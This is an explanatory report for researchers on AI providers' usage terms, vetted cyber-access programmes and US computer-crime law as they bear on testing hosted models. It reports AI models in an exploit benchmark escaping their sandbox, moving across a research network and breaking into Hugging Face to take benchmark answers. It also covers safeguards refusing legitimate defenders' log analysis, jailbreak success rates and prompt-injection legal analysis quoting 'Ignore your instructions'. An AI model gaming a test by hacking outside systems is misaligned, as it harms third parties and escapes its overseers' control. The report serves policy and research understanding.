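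| Company | Protection for research | Explained its enforcement | Gave reasons to users | Heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
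| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, without a legal promise | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their protection hard to rely on. OpenAI extended its protection to model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper, though the team still found the scope unclear. The team emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy but got no reply. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if researchers promptly reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the attack.

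Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but they describe one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

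This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how common they were. The team drew on its own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, and admits that the sample leaves out researchers who never started because they feared legal trouble or lacked access, which would hide some of the deterrent effect. But people with a bad experience have more reason to mention it, and the team was campaigning for a change in the rules. It also reported that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so researchers can learn from a written ban what the provider is entitled to do, but not much about how likely it is to act.

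In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Six of the audit's authors wrote it and based it on the same seven-company review, so it adds little independent evidence.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms

OpenAI's revised usage policy took effect on November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. The table combines these policies with both companies' consumer terms.

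| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Forbids "unsolicited safety testing" | Allows lawful tests of systems the user owns or has permission to test |
| Circumventing safeguards | Forbids it, but may grant exceptions to approved partners | Forbids it without prior authorisation |
| Reverse engineering | Forbids it, except where the law protects it | Forbids it, except where the law protects it |
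| Training other models on outputs | Forbids it for substitutes for OpenAI's models | Forbids it for any AI model without prior authorisation |
| Identity | Requires accurate account details | Requires accurate account details and asks some users for official identification |
| Termination | May act on a breach, a legal duty or a risk of harm | May act without notice if it believes the user broke the terms |
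| Appeal | Through customer support | Through its support centre |

A 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* already includes a ban on "unsolicited safety testing" but does not define the phrase. OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" in its rules on training other models, but does not say that this permission overrides the ban. Counting the flaws in code that a model writes for ordinary requests looks like permitted evaluation, while sending disguised requests for malware looks like forbidden testing and also breaks the rule against circumventing safeguards. Much research falls between these cases, such as asking openly for an exploit and recording whether the model refuses.

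OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* pays for reports of several kinds of flaw, including ways to evade an account ban, but it excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Jailbreak researchers therefore need a case-by-case exception, which OpenAI grants to specific partners. OpenAI may require written terms, and it limits each exception to the approved use and conditions.

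Anthropic's exemption for security research does not cover attacks on Claude itself, so jailbreaking the model requires separate authorisation from the company. Membership of Anthropic's programme for security professionals does not provide this authorisation. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the usage policy still applies to members in full.

OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering covers attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including models and algorithms. A study that infers a model's size or design from its answers could fall under this clause even if the researcher never accesses the company's code. Since November, OpenAI has also expressly forbidden attempts to extract a model's "protected reasoning" by bypassing safeguards.

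The rules on training are meant to stop rivals from copying a model cheaply, but they affect defensive work too. A team that uses 10,000 of Claude's answers to train a small AI model to recognise phishing needs Anthropic's authorisation, even though the new model does not compete with Claude. OpenAI's rule is narrower in that it concerns alternatives to OpenAI's own models and services, but broader in that it covers scores, labels and the selection of training data as well as outputs. A researcher who uses an OpenAI model to grade answers, then trains a rival chatbot on the grades, breaks the rule. OpenAI also applies the rule to evaluation results that someone later uses for such training, so a team should ask about this before it publishes a large set of responses.

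Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Publishing a sound paper about an embarrassing flaw could violate this clause. The word "reasonably" gives researchers some protection, but an explicit exemption for accurate research would give them much more.

Google's position on jailbreaks was similar in early 2025, when Stanford HAI listed Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude as systems whose owners' policies did not let researchers jailbreak them. Losing a Google account could also be more disruptive, since a researcher might lose email and documents along with the model. Terms.Law, a site that compares providers' contracts, notes that access to Gemini depends on the user's wider Google account and advises checking how a suspension would affect other services.

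### How providers enforce the rules

Enforcement usually begins with automatic filters. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes using automated detection and withdrawing access from people who appear to be planning violence. Longpre and colleagues report that, for GPT-4, OpenAI combined automated systems with human reviewers and could respond to violations with warnings, suspensions or bans.

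Anthropic's safeguards may block a request immediately, but the company states that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or close the account. In June 2024, it reserved such measures for cases where it had learned of a violation. Suspicion is a much lower threshold, although the current policy also adds a warning to the list of measures.

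Flagging can affect the research as well as the account. Anthropic's consumer terms let users opt out of training on their conversations, but the company may still train on conversations it flags for safety review. A researcher's secret test questions are the sort of material its systems would flag. If a later model is trained on those questions, a better score may show only that the test was in its training data.

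### What an appeal can achieve

An appeal is most useful when the provider has made a mistake. OpenAI promises to "work to make things right" if it has enforced its policy wrongly. A researcher whose ordinary programming question triggered a filter has a good case. One who sent 500 requests for phishing emails has a weaker case, because the policy does not treat a research purpose as a defence and the appeal is in effect a request for an exception after the fact.

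Researchers who appeal may also have to hand over personal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for government identification. The company revised its identity policy on 17 June, and its employee Thariq Shihipar publicly described the revision as an update to the appeals process. He said it affected a "small subset" of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned outright (TechCrunch, 2026). Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* added that the company could store a scan of the document, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. The revised policy did not apply to business or API customers, and Techzine found it unclear what would happen to consumers who refused.

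If the appeal fails, the contract offers few other remedies. Individual users in the United States must first try to settle a dispute with OpenAI informally. After 60 days, either side can take it to arbitration, a private process with a binding result. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. Where the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the fees from the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's consumer limit is $100 or six months' fees. Under these limits, a doctoral student who paid $20 a month and lost a year's work could recover a few hundred dollars at most.

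Anthropic forbids banned users to return through another account, such as a colleague's, and forbids other customers to give them access. A supervisor who lends a banned student a login to keep a project going therefore puts the whole group's access at risk.

### Can a provider tell a researcher from an attacker?

The best argument for strict terms is that researchers and criminals send the same requests. If a provider exempted everyone who wrote "this is for research", criminals would write it too. Longpre and colleagues, who want looser rules, acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling the two groups apart without notable cost to the developer.

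A program that guesses fairly well who is a researcher can still exempt more attackers than researchers. Suppose 1,000 attackers and 50 researchers send similar requests, and a program that reads only the text exempts 90% of the researchers and 10% of the attackers. It would exempt 45 researchers and 100 attackers, so more than two-thirds of those exempted would be attackers. If the provider used other evidence to cut the share of attackers exempted to 1%, it would exempt 45 researchers and 10 attackers. The real numbers are unknown, but as long as attackers greatly outnumber researchers, the error rate for attackers matters most.

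Providers can consider evidence besides the requests themselves. They can check a person's identity, employer and past work, or ask for a research plan before the tests begin. Anthropic already does some of this for security professionals, and accepts individual researchers into the lowest tier of its programme. The argument about identical requests therefore supports checking people in advance, but does not justify leaving a university team with a named supervisor and a written plan without a reliable way to get permission to test the model itself.

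Cohere's 2024 rule suggests another test, which is whether people report what they find, as researchers do and attackers generally do not. This works well for a study of political bias or leaked training data, where a provider can wait for the report without much danger. It works badly for a request that might yield a usable weapon or an exploit for a widely used program, because the harm may be done before any report is due. Strict advance approval makes sense for those requests but is much harder to justify for every safety test.

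Strict terms are still useful even though criminals ignore them, because a clear breach lets the provider close an account without proving criminal intent. A provider could keep that power and still state which tests it permits.

### Questions to settle in writing

A researcher should put the plan to the provider before sending the first query, and should not take silence for consent. If no answer comes, the safest course is to drop the doubtful tests or run them on an open-weight model. The request should ask for written answers to these questions:

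- Which contract covers this account, and which version of the usage policy applies if the rules change during the study?
- Does the provider consider the planned prompts permitted evaluation, or do they need special authorisation? Sample prompts will get a clearer answer than a description.
- Who at the company can give that authorisation, and which people, accounts, models and dates does it cover?
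- Will the permission prevent automatic suspension? If not, whom can the team contact when a filter stops the experiment?
- May the team use scripts in the app as well as the API, and how many requests may it send?
- Will the provider keep the test prompts out of its training data?
- May the team store and publish the outputs, share them with other researchers, or train a detection program on them?
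- Does the provider expect to see the results before publication, and can it delay or object to the paper?
- If the provider suspends the account, will other people at the same university lose access?

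## Applying for vetted access

When a provider's safeguards block a security experiment, the researcher can apply to a vetted access programme. OpenAI and Anthropic built theirs for people who defend software and networks. They are therefore much better suited to a researcher who wants a model's help finding flaws in a browser than to one who wants to find flaws in the model itself.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

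OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented it as a way to judge the person making a request as well as the request itself. In May the company added a specialised model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August it split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By early September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

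Blue is open to individuals and organisations. It reduces refusals on several general-purpose models for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in and checking that a fix works. Red covers exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points), and adds models that OpenAI trained for security work. OpenAI states that only business and enterprise customers can apply for Red. Some individuals may still have it by exception.

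An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. An organisation describes its security work and the account it expects to use. OpenAI then weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

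OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which members get through the Red tier, complied with 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it acts on the separate filters that screen requests and leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. The test used only very sensitive requests, so it is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with everyday defence. It also did not measure whether the answers worked.

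Blue access limits what members are allowed to do more than what the model can do. Sol with Blue did better than the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns. It also did better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

Blue does not reduce refusals on the newest models (Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol), although Red does. OpenAI is working on extending Blue to Astra. Until then, an independent researcher with full Blue approval faces the same safeguards on those models as any other customer.

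Approval also has no effect until an organisation's administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects, and some tools and models require a setting on each request as well. A team that forgets the setting could record hundreds of refusals that its approval would have prevented.

Members accept monitoring and restrictions, and make legal attestations about their use. They cannot share their access with customers or outsiders, and approval does not by itself stop OpenAI from retaining their data. Both tiers prohibit cyber abuse, which OpenAI defines to include dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Individuals can lose access if their plan or security key stops meeting the requirements, and may have to repeat the identity check. OpenAI warns that reapplying does not guarantee approval.

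### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own staff, states that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

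Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was open to applications from a wider range of security professionals, but at first it had only one level of access. Its email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which a customer received in September, limited that customer's approval to one account and the uses the customer had described. Blocks remained on mass data theft and on command-and-control infrastructure, the servers through which attackers direct hacked machines.

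In October, Anthropic replaced the single access level with three tiers. Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access, and do not need new approval for the current models.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
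| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest Mythos model, with safeguards that vary by tier. Anthropic is more generous than OpenAI here, because approved individuals get fewer refusals on its newest security model.

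Individuals need a government identity document and a description of their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must confirm that they use company accounts and devices, control outgoing network traffic and run background checks. They then provide evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry or a recent credit for discovering a flaw.

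A university can apply as an organisation, but Anthropic's list of Red Team evidence covers in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams, with no category for academic laboratories. The nearest fit is probably the in-house team, which needs proof of the wider organisation's security programme, such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted test report. A computer science group could easily supply published work, but it would depend on the university's security office for proof of the programme, and that office may have little to do with the group's research.

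Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic normally requires data retention so that it can monitor members for misuse, and its staff may review what its automated systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation with Red Team Access gives access to more people than the tier allows, even by accident, it loses that access in every workspace until the number is back within the limit.

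The programme changes only Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic names a similar programme for the life sciences, but none for fraud or propaganda. Defense Access would not help a researcher measuring how persuasive Claude's disinformation is.

### Using a model and testing it

Neither company lists studies of its own safeguards among the work its tiers cover. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test. Customers do not own OpenAI's models, and approval to use them with fewer refusals does not authorise attacks on them. Even a team with the highest tier of access therefore needs separate consent for a jailbreak study.

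Measuring a model's hacking ability is a borderline case. Suppose a team asks a model to exploit 200 old programs on the team's own isolated machines. The team is clearly allowed to attack these targets, and each task is ordinary security work, but the purpose is to learn about the model. OpenAI describes Daybreak as a programme for defensive work, so the team should say in its application that it plans to measure the model's hacking ability.

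The tier also determines how precisely the results measure a model's ability. If those 200 tasks were as sensitive as the ones in OpenAI's internal test, Sol with Blue would attempt about four and refuse the rest, so its underlying ability on the whole set could be almost anything. GPT-5.6-Cyber would attempt about 190, and the ten refusals would leave a range of possible success rates only five percentage points wide. However, that range would apply to the specialised model, not the one most customers use.

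### Academic schemes and government testers

Providers also offer academics subsidised access. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) described a year of free service roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription. OpenAI promised not to train models on participants' data, which would help a researcher keep test questions secret. Axios did not report any loosening of safeguards, so a security researcher in the scheme should still expect the model to decline some security questions.

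OpenAI's 2020 academic programme for GPT-3 was smaller but better suited to misuse research, which it expressly covered. The new scheme deals with cost and Daybreak deals with refusals during defensive work, so a graduate student could join both and still lack permission to test the model's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced that the company had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its cyber abilities and safeguards. Selected private evaluators can get similar access. In August, OpenAI (2026) explained that some outside tests use lowered safeguards to measure underlying ability, and disclosed that activity in tests at two partners had gone beyond the intended boundaries.

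These arrangements show that a provider can authorise tests of the model itself when it wants the results. They also depend on the provider remaining willing, as the September reports about the UK institute's access to new models suggested.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, became the best-known case of safeguards blocking defenders. It started with a test at OpenAI, which was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype could exploit known flaws on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its public products.

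The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. They found and exploited an unknown flaw in that server's software, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them. OpenAI believed all the evidence suggested that the models were pursuing a high score by extreme means.

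A malicious dataset made one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines run an attacker's code. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions launched from short-lived computing environments. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alarms, helped its staff notice the intrusion.

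The staff then had to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to leading hosted models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, while Schneier on Security wrote that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had refused.

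The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The team used the model to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and the team estimated that it would usually take days. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It found that the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets but found no tampering with public models.

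When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still did not know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI had noticed unusual activity during its own investigation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some of its credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July and admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

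Critics of the safeguards quickly cited the case. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that American companies gained nothing by limiting tasks that Chinese models would perform anyway. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Hugging Face depends on open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the refusals he described did happen.

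Hugging Face's own report was more restrained. It recommended that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case shows that ordinary safeguards can hinder a genuine defender when help is urgent. It provides much less evidence about vetted access, because OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only afterwards. The attacking models were running with reduced refusals, so the incident also shows why a provider might hesitate to lower safeguards even for people it trusts.

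### Refusals and lost accounts

Other reports suggest that Hugging Face's trouble was not unusual, although they do not establish how common it is. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models, without giving a rate. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* takes its title from the disruption to security teams' work caused by safeguards meant for the general public. Talos argues that most teams cannot afford to run a leading model themselves, so they have handed much of their analysis to a few providers. It advises teams to record how often each model refuses. Those records would also help researchers, because nobody outside the providers can yet say how refusals vary between types of work.

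Approval reduces refusals but does not eliminate them. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted customers, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests, and the company acknowledged that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Anthropic warns approved members that its filters may still block permitted work.

In August some of OpenAI's members lost their access. One customer wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that it had disappeared without warning after more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical fault and advised the customer to apply again. The customer was then found ineligible, and support could not restore the old approval or change the new result. Two others in the discussion described similar experiences, and one of them still did not know the reason after exchanging more than 20 messages with automated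 support.

OpenAI has since confirmed part of this account. It says it corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from affected individual accounts and apologised for "our error". It is unclear from that wording whether the fault had wrongly approved some people. Affected users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

Three people's forum complaints cannot establish how many accounts OpenAI affected, and none of the three said they had published anything critical of the company. Their complaints are evidence that the process is unreliable, but not that OpenAI retaliated against critics. Losing access halfway through an experiment would disrupt a researcher's work about as much in either case. A team that depends on vetted access should finish its most sensitive measurements early and plan what it can still report if the access ends.

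### The argument over vetting

The case for vetting is that it gives defenders a head start, and Glasswing is the strongest example. Its participants had about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of comparable models with weak safeguards. Discovering ten thousand vulnerabilities is a substantial result, but the number that the software's owners repaired in that time matters most.

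By late September, the hosted models' lead had shrunk. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, another model from Z.ai, was also strong at building complete exploits. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude's. Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that favours its own product. But an attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has much less reason to deceive a verification programme. Vetting still denies attackers whatever lead the hosted models retain, and it saves defenders from having to run a large model themselves.

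Some critics would go further and loosen restrictions for everyone. *When guardrails go wrong* points out that an open model helped Hugging Face's defenders when closed models did not. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the incident also raised fears that safeguards would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. These are good reasons to stop blocking log analysis, which mostly helps people understand past attacks, but weaker reasons to give every customer a model that writes new exploits. Hosted models may still be better at writing them than any model an attacker can download.

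Vetting also favours organisations that already have money and standing. Of the 17 members that OpenAI named in April, eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the rest were large technology or security companies. OpenAI has partly addressed this criticism by giving grants to smaller security firms and, in September, committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers. Subsidies do not help an independent researcher who wants Daybreak Red, because the obstacle is the applicant's status.

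Unclear criteria cause a different kind of unfairness. OpenAI's support staff cannot override an individual's failed check or explain why it failed. Anthropic publishes detailed lists of acceptable evidence, much of it from registries that an impostor would find hard to enter, so a provider can evidently explain more than OpenAI does. Some secrecy still makes sense when criminals might use an explanation to improve a false application. In October, Anthropic also gave general reasons for turning organisations away, including the risk that a government could compel access and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies, but its current guidance no longer includes them. OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, so the same applicant could get different answers from the two companies.

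Access can also depend on nationality and location. Daybreak is not available in every region, and Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. In June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Schneier on Security described Hugging Face as "probably excluded" from special access because of its French origins. OpenAI admitted the company in July, which counts against that explanation, at least for OpenAI. The wider concern is still reasonable, because a qualified researcher can do nothing to overcome a regional restriction.

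In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's vetting programme to the checks that banks run on their customers, with extra scrutiny for those they consider risky. He finds it unclear whether the company is mainly worried about safety or about its legal liability for AI-assisted attacks. Both motives support many of the same checks, but they could lead to different decisions when a researcher asks to test the model itself. A company concerned with safety would want to know about a serious weakness, while one concerned with liability might prefer that nobody documented it.

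That conflict of interest is the most serious problem for the research that this kind of access leaves out. A team using Claude to examine a browser depends on Anthropic as a supplier, but a team examining Claude would depend on Anthropic both to supply the model and to judge its application, even though Anthropic would be the subject of the findings. Bucknall and Trager's proposal for a review board independent of the company's own research would ease the problem, particularly if the board had to give reasons for refusing or withdrawing access. The provider could still require identity checks and secure machines, which address misuse without letting the company block research that might embarrass it.

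## Checking United States computer crime and copyright law

A provider's approval or refusal does not determine whether a study is legal. Breaking a usage policy is not necessarily a crime, and a researcher may still be liable to someone else, such as a customer whose data the test exposed, even if the provider does not object. The two most important federal statutes in the United States are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Providers can also sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.

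### What the CFAA prohibits

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, when the internet linked only about 2,000 computers, according to EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). EFF, a digital rights group, has campaigned for years to narrow the law. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020), a report for Congress, divides the prohibited conduct into seven categories. The two that matter most here are obtaining information and causing damage. Neither has an exception for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out.

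The information offence applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Courts apply it to practically any computer with an internet connection, and reading data on a screen probably counts as obtaining it. Access "without authorization" generally means access without permission, as when an outsider logs in with a stolen password. A person "exceeds authorized access" if they have permission to use a computer but obtain information that the permission does not cover. A first offence usually carries up to a year in prison, but the maximum rises to five years if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain.

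The main damage offence does not depend on whether someone had permission to use the computer, so a paying customer can commit it. It covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or a command and thereby intentionally damages a computer. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts generally hold that leaking a secret does not count, because the data remain complete and usable, but slowing a system down can. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a union could have caused damage by sending a building company so many calls and emails that the company's own calls and emails got through less easily. Two related offences cover reckless or unintended damage, but only by someone who had no authorisation to use the computer.

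A company that wants to sue under the CFAA usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating an incident and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost while the service was down. If an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, 34 hours of investigation would be enough. The Supreme Court has indicated that the loss must result from technological harm, such as corrupted files, which should make purely commercial or reputational complaints harder to bring. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) discusses companies that count the cost of repairing a flaw a researcher reported to them, which is a particularly awkward case for researchers. The flaw existed before the researcher found it, so charging the researcher for the repair would be hard to justify.

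### What the courts have decided about terms of service

When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms could be a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some required the user to get past a technical barrier, while others accepted a breach of contract as enough. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), published the same month, warned that testing a system in breach of its terms might be enough to violate the CFAA, depending on which court heard the case.

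In March 2020, a federal trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* (originally *Sandvig v. Sessions*) that breaking a consumer website's terms of service did not by itself violate the CFAA. The plaintiffs were academics who wanted to find out whether employment websites discriminated by race and gender. They planned to give the sites false information, which the terms prohibited, and asked the court in advance to protect them from prosecution. The judge dismissed the case because their plans were not criminal. Other courts do not have to follow that decision.

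The Supreme Court ruled on the issue in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up information in a police database for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The Court ruled for him by six votes to three, according to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. He had misused the database, but he was entitled to obtain the information in it. The Court described the test as "gates-up-or-down". A person either can or cannot access a computer, or a particular area within it, and a bad purpose does not remove access the person otherwise has.

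The decision largely removed the risk of criminal liability for using permitted information for a forbidden purpose. In a footnote, however, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and written policies do too. Fernick referred to legal barriers six months after the ruling, when the risk was smaller than in 2020 but still hard to measure.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the test to hiQ, a company that used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court thought hiQ would probably not be acting "without authorization", because anyone could view the profiles without a login and there was no gate to lower. This helps people who study public web pages more than people who study hosted models, because leading models generally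 require an account, as Longpre and colleagues note. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against the company.

### A paying user sends forbidden prompts

The researcher from the earlier example, who sends a model 500 requests for phishing emails, has probably not violated the CFAA. The provider's servers are covered computers and the replies are information, but the researcher has a valid account. To show that the researcher exceeded authorised access, a prosecutor would have to identify an area of the system that was closed to them and argue that the emails came from it.

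Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, give the most detailed analysis of this problem. They study prompt injection, which they define broadly as any input that makes a model act against its designer's aims, and find support in *Van Buren* for two readings of the CFAA. Some passages suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area to violate it. A user who only types into the ordinary prompt box has not done so, much like someone who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an "off limits" area is enough, however the person gets it. If a safety filter can put information off limits, a prompt that gets past the filter could be a crime. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not certain.

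*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompts as hacking. The user has only asked a question that the model will answer against its creator's wishes, without forging a password or breaking through a restriction in the code.

The strength of the case for liability probably depends on what the model returns. A phishing email did not exist until the model wrote it, so it is hard to argue that the researcher took it from a closed area. The case seems stronger for the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the provider adds to each conversation, because it existed beforehand and the provider meant to keep it from users. Private text that the model memorised in training is in between, because it existed before the request but is now spread through the parameters that produce every answer. Albert and colleagues suggest that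 courts might widen liability if they saw a model as one large database. Narrower liability seems at least as likely, since a user with permission to query an undivided database has no separate area to break into.

Prosecutors could also compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime law, considers SQL injection illegal under the CFAA. But a chatbot is supposed to follow instructions its users type in plain English, whereas a web form is supposed to treat what they type as data, so it is harder to say which instructions to a chatbot amount to a break-in.

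The damage offence is unlikely to apply if only the researcher sees the results. It becomes relevant if a test changes the model's behaviour for other customers or slows the service. A study of rare failures might need 30,000 queries, and the researcher can reduce the risk by staying within the provider's rate limits. The user must have intended the damage, so an unexpected slowdown would not meet this requirement, but a deliberate test of whether prompts can overload the service might.

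A defendant could also argue that the First Amendment bars the government from punishing someone for writing plain English. Albert and colleagues think that a damage charge based on a sentence like "Ignore your instructions" would probably fail for this reason. There is little precedent. In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued MIT students over a planned conference talk about weaknesses in its fare system, claiming that the talk would amount to sending damaging information to a computer. The judge doubted that the CFAA covered the talk, but the parties settled before he wrote an opinion. However, courts have allowed the government to regulate code for what it does, and a prompt that reliably triggers a certain action resembles code more than a conference talk does.

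### A banned user returns under a new account

The legal risk rises sharply once a provider has banned someone. Albert and colleagues think that a person without any authorisation clearly violates the CFAA by obtaining any information from a model. If a ban withdraws all authorisation, even asking an innocent question from a new account could be an offence.

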